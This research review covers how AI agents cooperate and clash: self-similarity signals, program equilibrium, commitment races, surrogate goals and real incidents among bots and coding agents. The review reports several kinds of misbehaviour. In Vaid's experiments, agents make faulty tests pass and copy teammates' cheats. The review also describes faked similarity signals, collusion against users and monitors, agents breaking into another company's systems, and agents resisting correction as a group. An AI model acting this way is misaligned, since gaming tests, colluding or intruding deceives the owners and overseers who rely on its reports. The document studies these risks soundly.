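The best results are close to what a mediator achieved in *CoopEval*. But on the exam questions, the models judged themselves to be similar even though their answers often differed, and these similarity scores raised cooperation from 2% to 62%. The players benefited because they all trusted the scores. An agent that understood this could present a false score to get others to cooperate and then defect. Kundu and colleagues warn that fabricated signals could manipulate deployed agents and that similar agents may collude against users. Agents that can inspect each other's source code would have firmer evidence of how the others will act.

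Simply telling a model that it faces itself has less predictable effects. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, ran a 20-round public goods game in which two players each received 10 points a round and decided how many to contribute. They told some models that the other player was "another AI agent" and others that it was the same model. The second claim was always false, because GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick against Qwen3.

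When the prompt told both players to put their own payoff first, GPT-4o contributed an average of 3.0 points more per round if it believed it was playing against itself, and Sonnet 4 contributed 3.3 more. When the prompt told both to put collective welfare first, the same belief lowered their contributions by 2.3 and 0.4 points. The paper's text describes the pairs with the selfish prompt as giving less, but its figures show that they gave more. These effects mostly shrank when Long and Teplica reworded the prompt, stopped repeating the rules each round and stopped asking for reasoning. With the selfish prompt, the belief then raised GPT-4o's contribution by only 0.1 points and Sonnet 4's by only 0.5.

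These models are old, and a name may be the wrong thing to test. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found cooperation depends on whether an agent expects the other to reason as it does, rather than on whether they are the same model. Copies may also not know they are facing copies. The agents that fought over a shared server ran on one model, but at first they didn't know the others existed.

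### Conduct that spreads

Agents can also become more alike by copying each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct solution could pass it. Vaid instructed them not to write code just to satisfy the test and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. Most of the 17 experiments used copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and many let each agent read a record of its teammates' work.

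| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows don't mean much. But Vaid also compared cases where only the label on a cheat changed, and agents copied the cheat far more often when it was labeled "accepted". One explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. When one added sentence told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Another explanation is that agents learn a working method from the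 record, which would help explain why many copied even rejected cheats.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no work was marked as accepted. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

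Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted. A warning in the team chat reduced cheating, but a warning in the record did not.

Shared weights can't explain these differences, because the weights were the same in every row of the table. Because they share weights, copies respond alike to the same record. Vaid's experiments show that one agent's conduct can put that record in front of all the others, which makes a rare fault common. This imitation isn't limited to copies of one model. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%, and the share of GPT-5.6 Terra agents from 17% to 58%.

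Weights still affect how susceptible an agent is. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other Claude models, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Cheating on a test harms the owner who relies on the test, not another agent, and Vaid didn't test whether sabotage or retaliation spreads in the same way. There is some evidence from a real attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems and one of them gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. Anderson cautions that agents probably found the group's message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have been more a justification for their behaviour than its cause.

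Behavior an agent picks up from other agents may be easier to remove than a fault in the weights. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the record for one problem, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty. When the first problem's record was also empty, 32% cheated on the next one. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared with the old context. A restart won't help much if the cheat is still in the shared record, because the fresh copy will read it.

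## Can agents avoid conflict by showing their code or binding themselves?

Two programs that can read each other's source code can cooperate in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, even if their owners are entirely selfish. People can't do this because they can't inspect each other's intentions. But the same abilities may also cause conflict, because an agent that can make a believable promise can make a believable threat.

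### Comparing texts

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Each player submits a program instead of a move. The program takes the other player's source code as input and outputs a move. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the usual payoffs, two players who submit this program get 3 points each. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

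*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that one extra comment in the code breaks this arrangement. A comment is a note for human readers that the computer ignores, but it makes the texts differ, so both programs defect. Two companies that wrote their agents separately would fail the test even if both wanted to cooperate.

### Running the other program

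A sturdier program would check what its opponent does instead of how the opponent's code is written. It could simulate the opponent playing against it and then copy the opponent's move. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

Oesterheld's repair adds a small amount of chance. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, describes the resulting program, ε-grounded FairBot:

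1. With probability ε, cooperate without running the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and copy its move.

When two FairBots meet, each simulation has a probability ε of being the last. With ε = 0.05, the chain has 20 steps on average, and the chance that it continues past 200 is about 1 in 30,000. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate.

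A program that always defects against FairBot gets 5 points with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages 1.2 at ε = 0.05. More generally, suppose an opponent cooperates with probability *p*. FairBot then cooperates with probability *q* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*, and the opponent's expected score is 1 + 4*q* − *p* − *pq*. If ε is at most 1/3, this score is highest at *p* = 1, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. FairBot works much like tit-for-tat but responds to a simulated move instead of a past one. It works regardless of the comments or variable names in the opponent's code.

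Simulation becomes harder with more players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that in a three-player game, a program that simulates each of the others with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. At ε = 0.05, each program starts an average of 1.9 simulations, so the total tends to grow without limit.

### Proving that the other will cooperate

Other programs rely on proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Its proof system can prove only true statements, so no opponent can exploit it.

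Two DupocBots can cooperate, even though each needs a proof that the other will find a proof. The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement itself. Here, a proof that both programs cooperate would cause both to cooperate, so such a proof exists, and the programs find it if they search far enough. Oesterheld showed that programs of this kind also cooperate with ε-grounded FairBot.

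Small changes in a program can have surprising results. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, while CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) found many counterintuitive outcomes among such programs, but the result of DupocBot against CupodBot remained an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their proof system. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns one program into the other, so their moves must be opposite. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates and gets nothing.

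### Language models that read and write strategies

Showing code used to work only in theory because unfamiliar programs were too hard to read. In an open tournament in 2013, programs received each other's source code, but the top three ignored it and played randomly, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026).

Language models can read such code fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time on code without comments or informative class names, and 84% of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict.

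The researchers then had copies of Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, with each agent able to read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents sometimes wrote code mainly to mislead, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. The researchers also ran a simulation in which more successful types of agent became more common. Plain payoff-maximisers took over in the Coin Game, while in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable.

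We can learn little from these results about transparency itself, because the main comparisons varied the agents' objectives, and all agents could see their opponents' code. The games also lasted several rounds, so the agents could sustain cooperation through tit-for-tat. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round of programming and much less afterwards.

Glass replaced code with plain-English descriptions of strategies. One player, the dictator, sees how the other would act as dictator, then either splits a sum equally or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' descriptions and applied the dictator's strategy. Of nine strategies, the most successful was to share only with players who would share in return. Always sharing came eighth. Never sharing came last because only players who always shared gave anything to a player who never did.

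In this game, with a sum of 60, a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one, because Glass assumed that extra money matters less to a player who already has some. Even so, two conditional cooperators took everything from each other. One punished players who were generous to everybody, because such generosity rewards exploiters, and the other punished anyone who would take from those generous players. They could read each other's rules, but transparency didn't resolve the conflict because it was a case of the normative disagreement that Stastny and colleagues describe.

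### What an agent can show about itself

In Glass's game, the published strategy always determined the move. No short text determines what a real language-model agent will do. Its behaviour depends on billions of weights, its instructions, its memory and its tools, and each kind of disclosure leaves something out.

| What the agent discloses | What another agent can learn | What remains uncertain |
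|---|---|---|
| Weights | Which model it runs on, and how a copy responds | Its instructions, memory and tools |
| Prompt | What its owner asked for | Whether the model will obey |
| Logs | What it did before | What it will do in a new situation |
| Answers to test questions | How it behaves in similar tests | How it behaves when it can tell that the situation is real |

Matching weights are much weaker evidence than matching programs that two agents will act alike, since two copies of a model can have opposite instructions. The agents that fought over Anthropic's shared server were copies of the same model. An agent would learn more by running a copy of the other agent with its full context, but this would also reveal secrets such as the highest price the other agent's owner will pay.

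Nobody can yet produce the kind of proof DupocBot requires about how a large language model will act. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between their toy programs and such models. They expect research into models' internal computations to help identify features that other agents can rely on. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) takes a less demanding approach, using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's policies, but this gives up the guarantee that a proof would provide.

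An owner might also show one program and run another, or change the prompt after an inspection. A neutral host could prevent this by running both agents itself. Hardware that signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded could also help. Either method can confirm which model and prompt are in use, but not how the model will respond to the prompt.

Some promises are easier to check afterwards. For example, logs could be used to check whether an agent made a payment it had promised. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies agreements that rely on such commitments. Checking afterwards deters cheating only if the agent still has something to lose, such as a deposit.

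### How much verification is enough?

Imperfect inspection can make cheating unprofitable. Suppose an agent cooperates unless it detects that its opponent plans to defect, which it does with probability *d*. With the usual payoffs, a defector expects 5 − 4*d* points, while a cooperator gets 3 if the inspector raises no false alarms, so cheating is unprofitable when *d* is above one half. The best model in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test was far more accurate than that, but the programs in the test weren't written to fool it. A dishonest owner would search for the program that inspectors are most likely to misread.

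Duclaux and colleagues prove that inspection doesn't change the possible equilibrium outcomes if both players can always change what their program does without changing what the other observes. Testing an agent from outside has this weakness, because the agent can behave well on the test questions and differently on everything else. Tests deter cheating only if the agent can't distinguish them from real use.

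They also simulated populations of eight kinds of program with different amounts of information about their opponents. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. Populations always ended up cooperating above a certain level of transparency, and nearly always ended up defecting below it. That threshold depended on how sure programs had to be that they faced a suitable partner before they would cooperate. For programs that required at least 50% certainty, it was 0.14 with signals based on behaviour and 0.07 with signals based on the text of the code. For those that required 80% certainty, it was 0.48 with signals based on behaviour. Programs that required complete certainty needed full transparency.

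The payoffs and the set of programs stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of transparency, though only for very simple agents. Duclaux and colleagues treat the cooperation as a danger, because if one AI system is supposed to report another's misbehaviour, being able to verify each other's code could help them collude instead.

### Threats and the race to commit

The ability to make binding commitments also makes extortion possible. Suppose the first player's program cooperates 60% of the time if the second player always cooperates, and otherwise always defects. The second player averages 1.8 points if it gives in and gets at most 1 if it resists. When it gives in, the first player averages 3.8. This extortionate outcome can be an equilibrium, as can mutual cooperation. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026)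 notes that commitments can typically support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee for itself, so the players still have to settle on one.

Threats are often hard to believe because carrying them out harms the threatener. An agent can remove that doubt by showing that its code forces it to follow through. Transparency might therefore make aggressive commitments more attractive, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*.

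A research agenda from the same organisation, the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes how this could lead to a race. Two AI systems could each create a successor bound to demand 60% of a disputed resource before either has time to verify what the other has done. The successors would then be stuck with incompatible demands, the deadlock that Clifton's fallback commitments are meant to prevent.

A game in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) shows why an agent might take this risk. Two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each can either send its army to demand it or hold back.

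| | Second country demands | Second country holds back |
|---|---|---|
| First country demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| First country holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If one country visibly commits to its demand first, the other does best to hold back, so the first country gets 2 points. Now suppose neither can see the other's commitment in time, and each thinks the other has already committed with probability *x*. Committing is worth 2 − 5*x* on average and holding back is worth 1 − *x*, so committing is better whenever *x* is below one quarter. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each commits a quarter of the time, they go to war one time in 16, and each averages 0.75 points. The advantage of being first also gives agents a reason to commit before they have learned much about each other.

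Faster verification would reduce the number of accidental clashes, but would also increase the reward for committing first. The outside enforcement that made contracts work in *CoopEval* doesn't solve this problem either, because the parties must first agree on the contract.

### Surrogate goals

Since threats may be hard to prevent, some researchers want to make them less harmful. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves a market. Bob could give his AI agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal designed to attract threats. The agent would then give as much weight to preventing Alice from burning $100 as to preventing her from spending it on advertisements. Alice could threaten to burn the money instead, which would harm Bob less if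 she carried out the threat.

Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $400 and his agent refuses 70% of threats. Without the surrogate goal, each threat costs Bob an average of $280 in damage from the advertisements. With it, Alice burns her money when the agent refuses, and Bob suffers no damage. Her chance of getting what she wants is still 30%, and a failed threat still costs her $100.

If the agent reacts to both threats in the same way, though, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one, so Bob could have the agent give in slightly less often to the original threat. Both threats must also have the same downsides for Alice. If advertisements could get her sued and burning money could not, the surrogate goal might encourage her to make more threats.

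Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether older language models could follow such a goal in 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company threatens a restaurant owner by saying it will spread damaging rumours or, in the surrogate version, burn its own money. A simple prompt explaining the surrogate goal worked poorly. Models responded to both kinds of threat in nearly the same way when they were trained on examples or when the task was split into three separate prompts. With the split prompts, the model decided whether the text contained a surrogate threat, rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and then responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original.

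The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats, and the researchers had to tell models not to give in to pointless threats, such as one to bake pineapple pizzas. The study had no second agent playing Alice, so it didn't test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat.

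### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however they would have bargained otherwise. In the desert game, the countries could agree to send political leaders without armies. They would tell their representatives to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were worth −3, the value of a war. The representatives would face the same choices and payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands, but a clash would now be harmless.

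| What the representatives do | Real payoffs with armies | Real payoffs with leaders only |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both hold back | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If each country still makes its demand a quarter of the time, the average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. A simple agreement to hold back would also give each country 1 point, but a country that expects to win 2 would refuse it. The leaders-only agreement is attractive even if both countries expect to win, because it changes only what happens when they are wrong.

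Similarly, two AI systems could bargain as usual but agree to accept the result of a simulated war if they can't reach a deal. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds such fallbacks into the programs. If their original moves would clash, the programs "renegotiate" and choose an outcome better for both.

### Why agents might not adopt them

An agent might demand more once it knows that a clash will be harmless. In the leaders-only game, a representative that uses the real payoffs should always demand, because demanding earns 1 instead of 0 if the opponent also demands, and 2 instead of 1 if it doesn't. Suppose the opponent honestly keeps treating a clash as a war and demands a quarter of the time. The cheating side then averages 1.75 points and the honest side averages 0.25, which is less than the 0.75 it averaged in the original game.

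The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests that agents join such an agreement only if joining doesn't make the other side demand more. To check this, an agent may have to verify what the other would have done without the agreement. With a neural network, that is even harder than verifying what it will do. The Center suggests that a surrogate goal might avoid this difficulty, since the other side would only need to verify that the agent has the goal.

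The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games at each of several sizes and found that allowing side payments made safe improvements considerably more common and more valuable. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on one, because the players could bargain over who pays whom. An agent that insists on its favourite improvement can recreate the original conflict, even though both sides would prefer any improvement to none.

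Surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other commitments, and a race to commit leaves little time for this. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that a normally sensible rule, that an AI must never change its values without human approval, could prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal when no human is available to approve it.

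The organisation expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it doesn't think this is certain enough to rely on. In its informal experience, current models mostly reason poorly about the idea, even when given a lot of explanation. It plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without first considering safer alternatives.

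## Has conflict between AI systems been seen outside experiments?

Automated systems have undone each other's work in public, but the best-documented cases involve simple programs with fixed rules, and many of these cases looked harmless on closer examination. Researchers have also measured how often code changes by language-model agents clash, though most of those clashes are probably miscoordination.

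### Bots on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers run programs called bots that repair links, remove vandalism and update notices. Editors and bots can undo a change by restoring an earlier version of the page, which Wikipedians call a revert. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) counted reverts in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 in *Even good bots fight*. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the ten years, compared with 3 times for humans. Bots were also more likely than people to return a revert, and some of these exchanges lasted for years.

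The gap between 105 and 3 exaggerates how much the bots fought, because bots make far more edits than people. Tsvetkova and colleagues pointed this out and found that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans'.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, objected that a revert often isn't a disagreement. In March 2013, a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days. Those bots had spent years adding links between language editions. Wikipedia had since moved the links to a central database, and volunteers had approved Addbot to remove the old ones.

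Bots also revert each other when one editor undoes another's change. In 2009, an editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot redirected an old title to the new one. Later that year, another editor changed the name back, and a second bot, running the same code and doing the same job as the first, restored the earlier redirect.

Link repairs of these two kinds made up 95.8% of the 561,936 times one bot reverted another on articles in seven languages. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot never responded. Geiger and Halfaker then looked for pairs that had reverted each other on the same page within 180 days and weren't doing known routine work. This left 3,007 reverts, about 0.5% of the total, and their most cautious estimate of the share of real fights was no more than 4%. Their data run past 2010 and include the 2013 clean-up, so the share may have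 been higher in the years Tsvetkova and colleagues studied.

Some conflicts were real. In July 2016, CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, CyberBot II deleted it again, and the two reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages. Their developers agreed about what the bots should do, so this was miscoordination. Mathbot and FrescoBot also miscoordinated, more slowly, with 41 reverts over the format of links from 2010 to 2012.

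Mathbot was also involved in a conflict in the strict sense. Its developer wanted an index of mathematics articles to include certain links, but other volunteers' bots kept replacing them, as Wikipedia's guidelines recommended. The bots' owners disagreed about what the index was for. After two months and 17,500 words of debate, they settled on separate lists for the mathematics editors.

Wikipedians had already noticed and resolved every fight that Geiger and Halfaker found. But 962 of the 3,007 suspicious reverts remained unclassified, so some fights may have gone unnoticed.

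### Two pricing rules and a market crash

In April 2011, the price of a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, reached $23,698,655.93 on Amazon. Eisen (2011) checked the page repeatedly and explained the cause in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, one seller's program set its price to 0.9983 times the other seller's. A few hours later, the second seller's program set its price to 1.270589 times the first seller's. Together, these steps raised both prices by about 27% a day. At that rate, a price of $100 would pass $23 million in less than eight weeks.

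The first seller presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that the second didn't own a copy and planned to buy the first seller's if an order came in, so it needed a higher price to make a profit. The sellers had different interests, and both would have done better with prices that somebody might pay. This fits the definition of conflict, even though neither rule was meant to harm the other seller. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the rise. The day after the peak, the first seller's price fell to $106.23, and the second's soon followed.

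The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is a less convincing example. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account, in which a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 stock index futures worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so heavier trading made it sell faster even while prices were falling. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, while the high-frequency traders and other middlemen together never held more than about 6,000. The exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price stabilised.

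The Dow Jones index fell by roughly 1,000 points that day. According to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*, the official investigation found that high-frequency trading didn't cause the crash but may have made it worse. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. One badly designed program sold more than the market could absorb, and much of what sellers lost went to whoever bought at the low prices. The crash therefore doesn't seem to have been mainly a case of conflict or miscoordination.

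### Language-model agents in shared code

Coding agents usually work on separate copies of a project and submit their changes as pull requests. If two changes alter the same lines, the software that combines them stops and reports a "merge conflict". A merge conflict isn't necessarily conflict as defined here, since two agents working for the same person can easily cause one.

*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) examines 33,596 pull requests by agents in 2,807 projects. In 40.2% of the projects, at least two of these pull requests were open at the same time. The researchers took one such pair from each of 747 projects and tried to combine the two changes. They were able to test 716 of the pairs.

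| Pair of pull requests | Pairs tested | Pairs that clashed |
|---|---|---|
| From the same product, such as two from OpenAI's Codex | 601 | 19.8% |
| From different products | 115 | 41.7% |

In about a quarter of the clashes over individual files, one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted. In another 15%, both had created a file with the same name but different contents. The test can't detect changes that combine cleanly but then break the program, so it underestimates how often two changes are incompatible.

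The difference between the rows doesn't show that agents from rival companies get along worse. Projects that use several products may differ from others in many ways, and some developers may give two products the same task to compare them. Also, only 0.5% of all overlapping pairs came from different products.

*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared agents' changes with the existing code, which people or other agents may have written. Of 107,026 pull requests, 27.67% clashed with it. Xu and colleagues describe this as the rate for all pull requests by agents, but the sample left out those that projects had accepted, so the overall rate could be quite different. Changes of about two lines clashed 9.9% of the time, and changes of about 25 lines clashed nearly 30% of the time.

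None of these figures measure sabotage. The software blocks conflicting changes before either agent can overwrite the other's work, and somebody then decides what to keep. The agents that fought over Anthropic's server had no such protection. Outsiders lack the details needed to tell whether agents in the real deployment that inspired Anthropic's experiment sabotaged one another or merely got in each other's way. Anderson reviews the best-known incidents of 2025 and 2026 involving several language-model agents, in which the agents acted together against outsiders rather than against each other.

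### Who would notice?

The older cases came to light because somebody could see both sides of them.

| Case | Who had the records | How people found out |
|---|---|---|
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | Anyone, through Wikipedia's edit history | Somebody raised it on a discussion page after more than two years |
| The book about flies | Anyone, through the prices on Amazon | A biologist's lab wanted to buy a copy |
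| Flash crash | The exchange, which gave its trading records to a regulator | Everyone saw prices fall, but the explanation took months |
| A clash between two companies' agents | Each company, for its own agent | Somebody would have to compare the two sets of logs |

Suppose one company's agent deletes a file on a shared system because it assumes the file is no longer needed, and this breaks a job that another company's agent is running. The first company's log shows a successful clean-up, and the second's shows an unexplained fault. Neither company has much reason to suspect that their agents came into conflict.

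An agent's own account of its work may be inaccurate. While CyberBot II was deleting references, it labelled its edits "Rescuing 1 sources", and only the edit history showed the deletions. Anderson also knows of no current monitoring method that examines the records of several agents together.

The operator of a shared platform can see more than an outsider. On the day of the flash crash, the exchange recorded which accounts were buying and selling in every futures trade. The public data left out the traders' identities, so an outsider couldn't have worked out who traded with whom. Even with the full records, US regulators took almost five months, until 30 September, to release their main findings, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

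An owner who discovers a clash may also repair the damage without publishing anything. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, but it can't include events that nobody has described. It does include Eisen's post, under a title that attributes the incident to Amazon's pricing and doesn't mention the two sellers' programs, so someone searching for conflicts between automated systems could easily miss it.

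Even the public record of shared code may shrink. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports that agents opened more than 17 million pull requests in June 2026, and that GitHub now lets projects turn pull requests off. The software company Zed has done this for Delta, a tool in which developers review and combine changes while talking to coding agents. By mid-September, 33 people had made 570 changes to Delta, all of which a study of new pull requests would miss.

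### Why developers mostly test models alone

Developers could test for conflict before releasing a model, but few of their published tests involve more than one agent. In August 2026, Anderson found only two exceptions in system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model. One was a set of basic tests of how well Claude Opus 5 works with other agents, and the other was Vending-Bench Arena, the simulated market.

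Testing each model separately can miss problems that appear only in groups. Anderson cites one study in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone, and another showing that agents that accept human correction individually can resist it as a group.

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argued in a 2025 essay that no framework requires or enables AI companies to test how their agents interact with other companies' agents. It proposed secure, neutral environments for such tests. Simpler tests are possible without a framework, and Andon Labs has already run released models from several companies against one another. Unreleased models are harder to test this way because their developers would have to give rivals or a third party access before launch.

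The number of possible combinations also makes testing harder. Ten models can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and each may behave differently when its agents have different instructions or tools. Testers would have to choose the combinations most likely to occur in practice, which is difficult when hardly anyone records which agents meet.

### A forecast for international security

SIPRI's essay also considers what could happen if states use agents to attack and defend computer networks. An attacking agent might learn that more aggressive attacks get it into more systems, while a defending agent might learn that active defence works better than passive defence. Each would then give the other more reason to escalate, and without human oversight, the two states could end up in a series of cyberattacks that neither had planned.

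This is a forecast, and the essay gives no example of it happening. The mechanism is plausible, because the agents on Anthropic's server escalated in a similar way. But nobody was supervising them, whereas a state might require human approval before its agent strikes back. The essay's main historical precedent, the flash crash, is also weak. The essay attributes the crash partly to escalating interactions between high-frequency traders, but those traders were behaving much as usual.

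SIPRI also warns of accidents between agents on the same side. For example, agents running a laboratory might fail to coordinate on safety rules and release a dangerous pathogen. People could also interfere with communication between agents to steal information or spread false reports.

The essay describes agents as able to do only fairly simple tasks, such as booking flights, which is no longer true. Its cyber scenario would be unusually hard to investigate. Each state would probably keep its agent's logs secret, and the other would see only the attacks, without knowing whether a person had ordered them.
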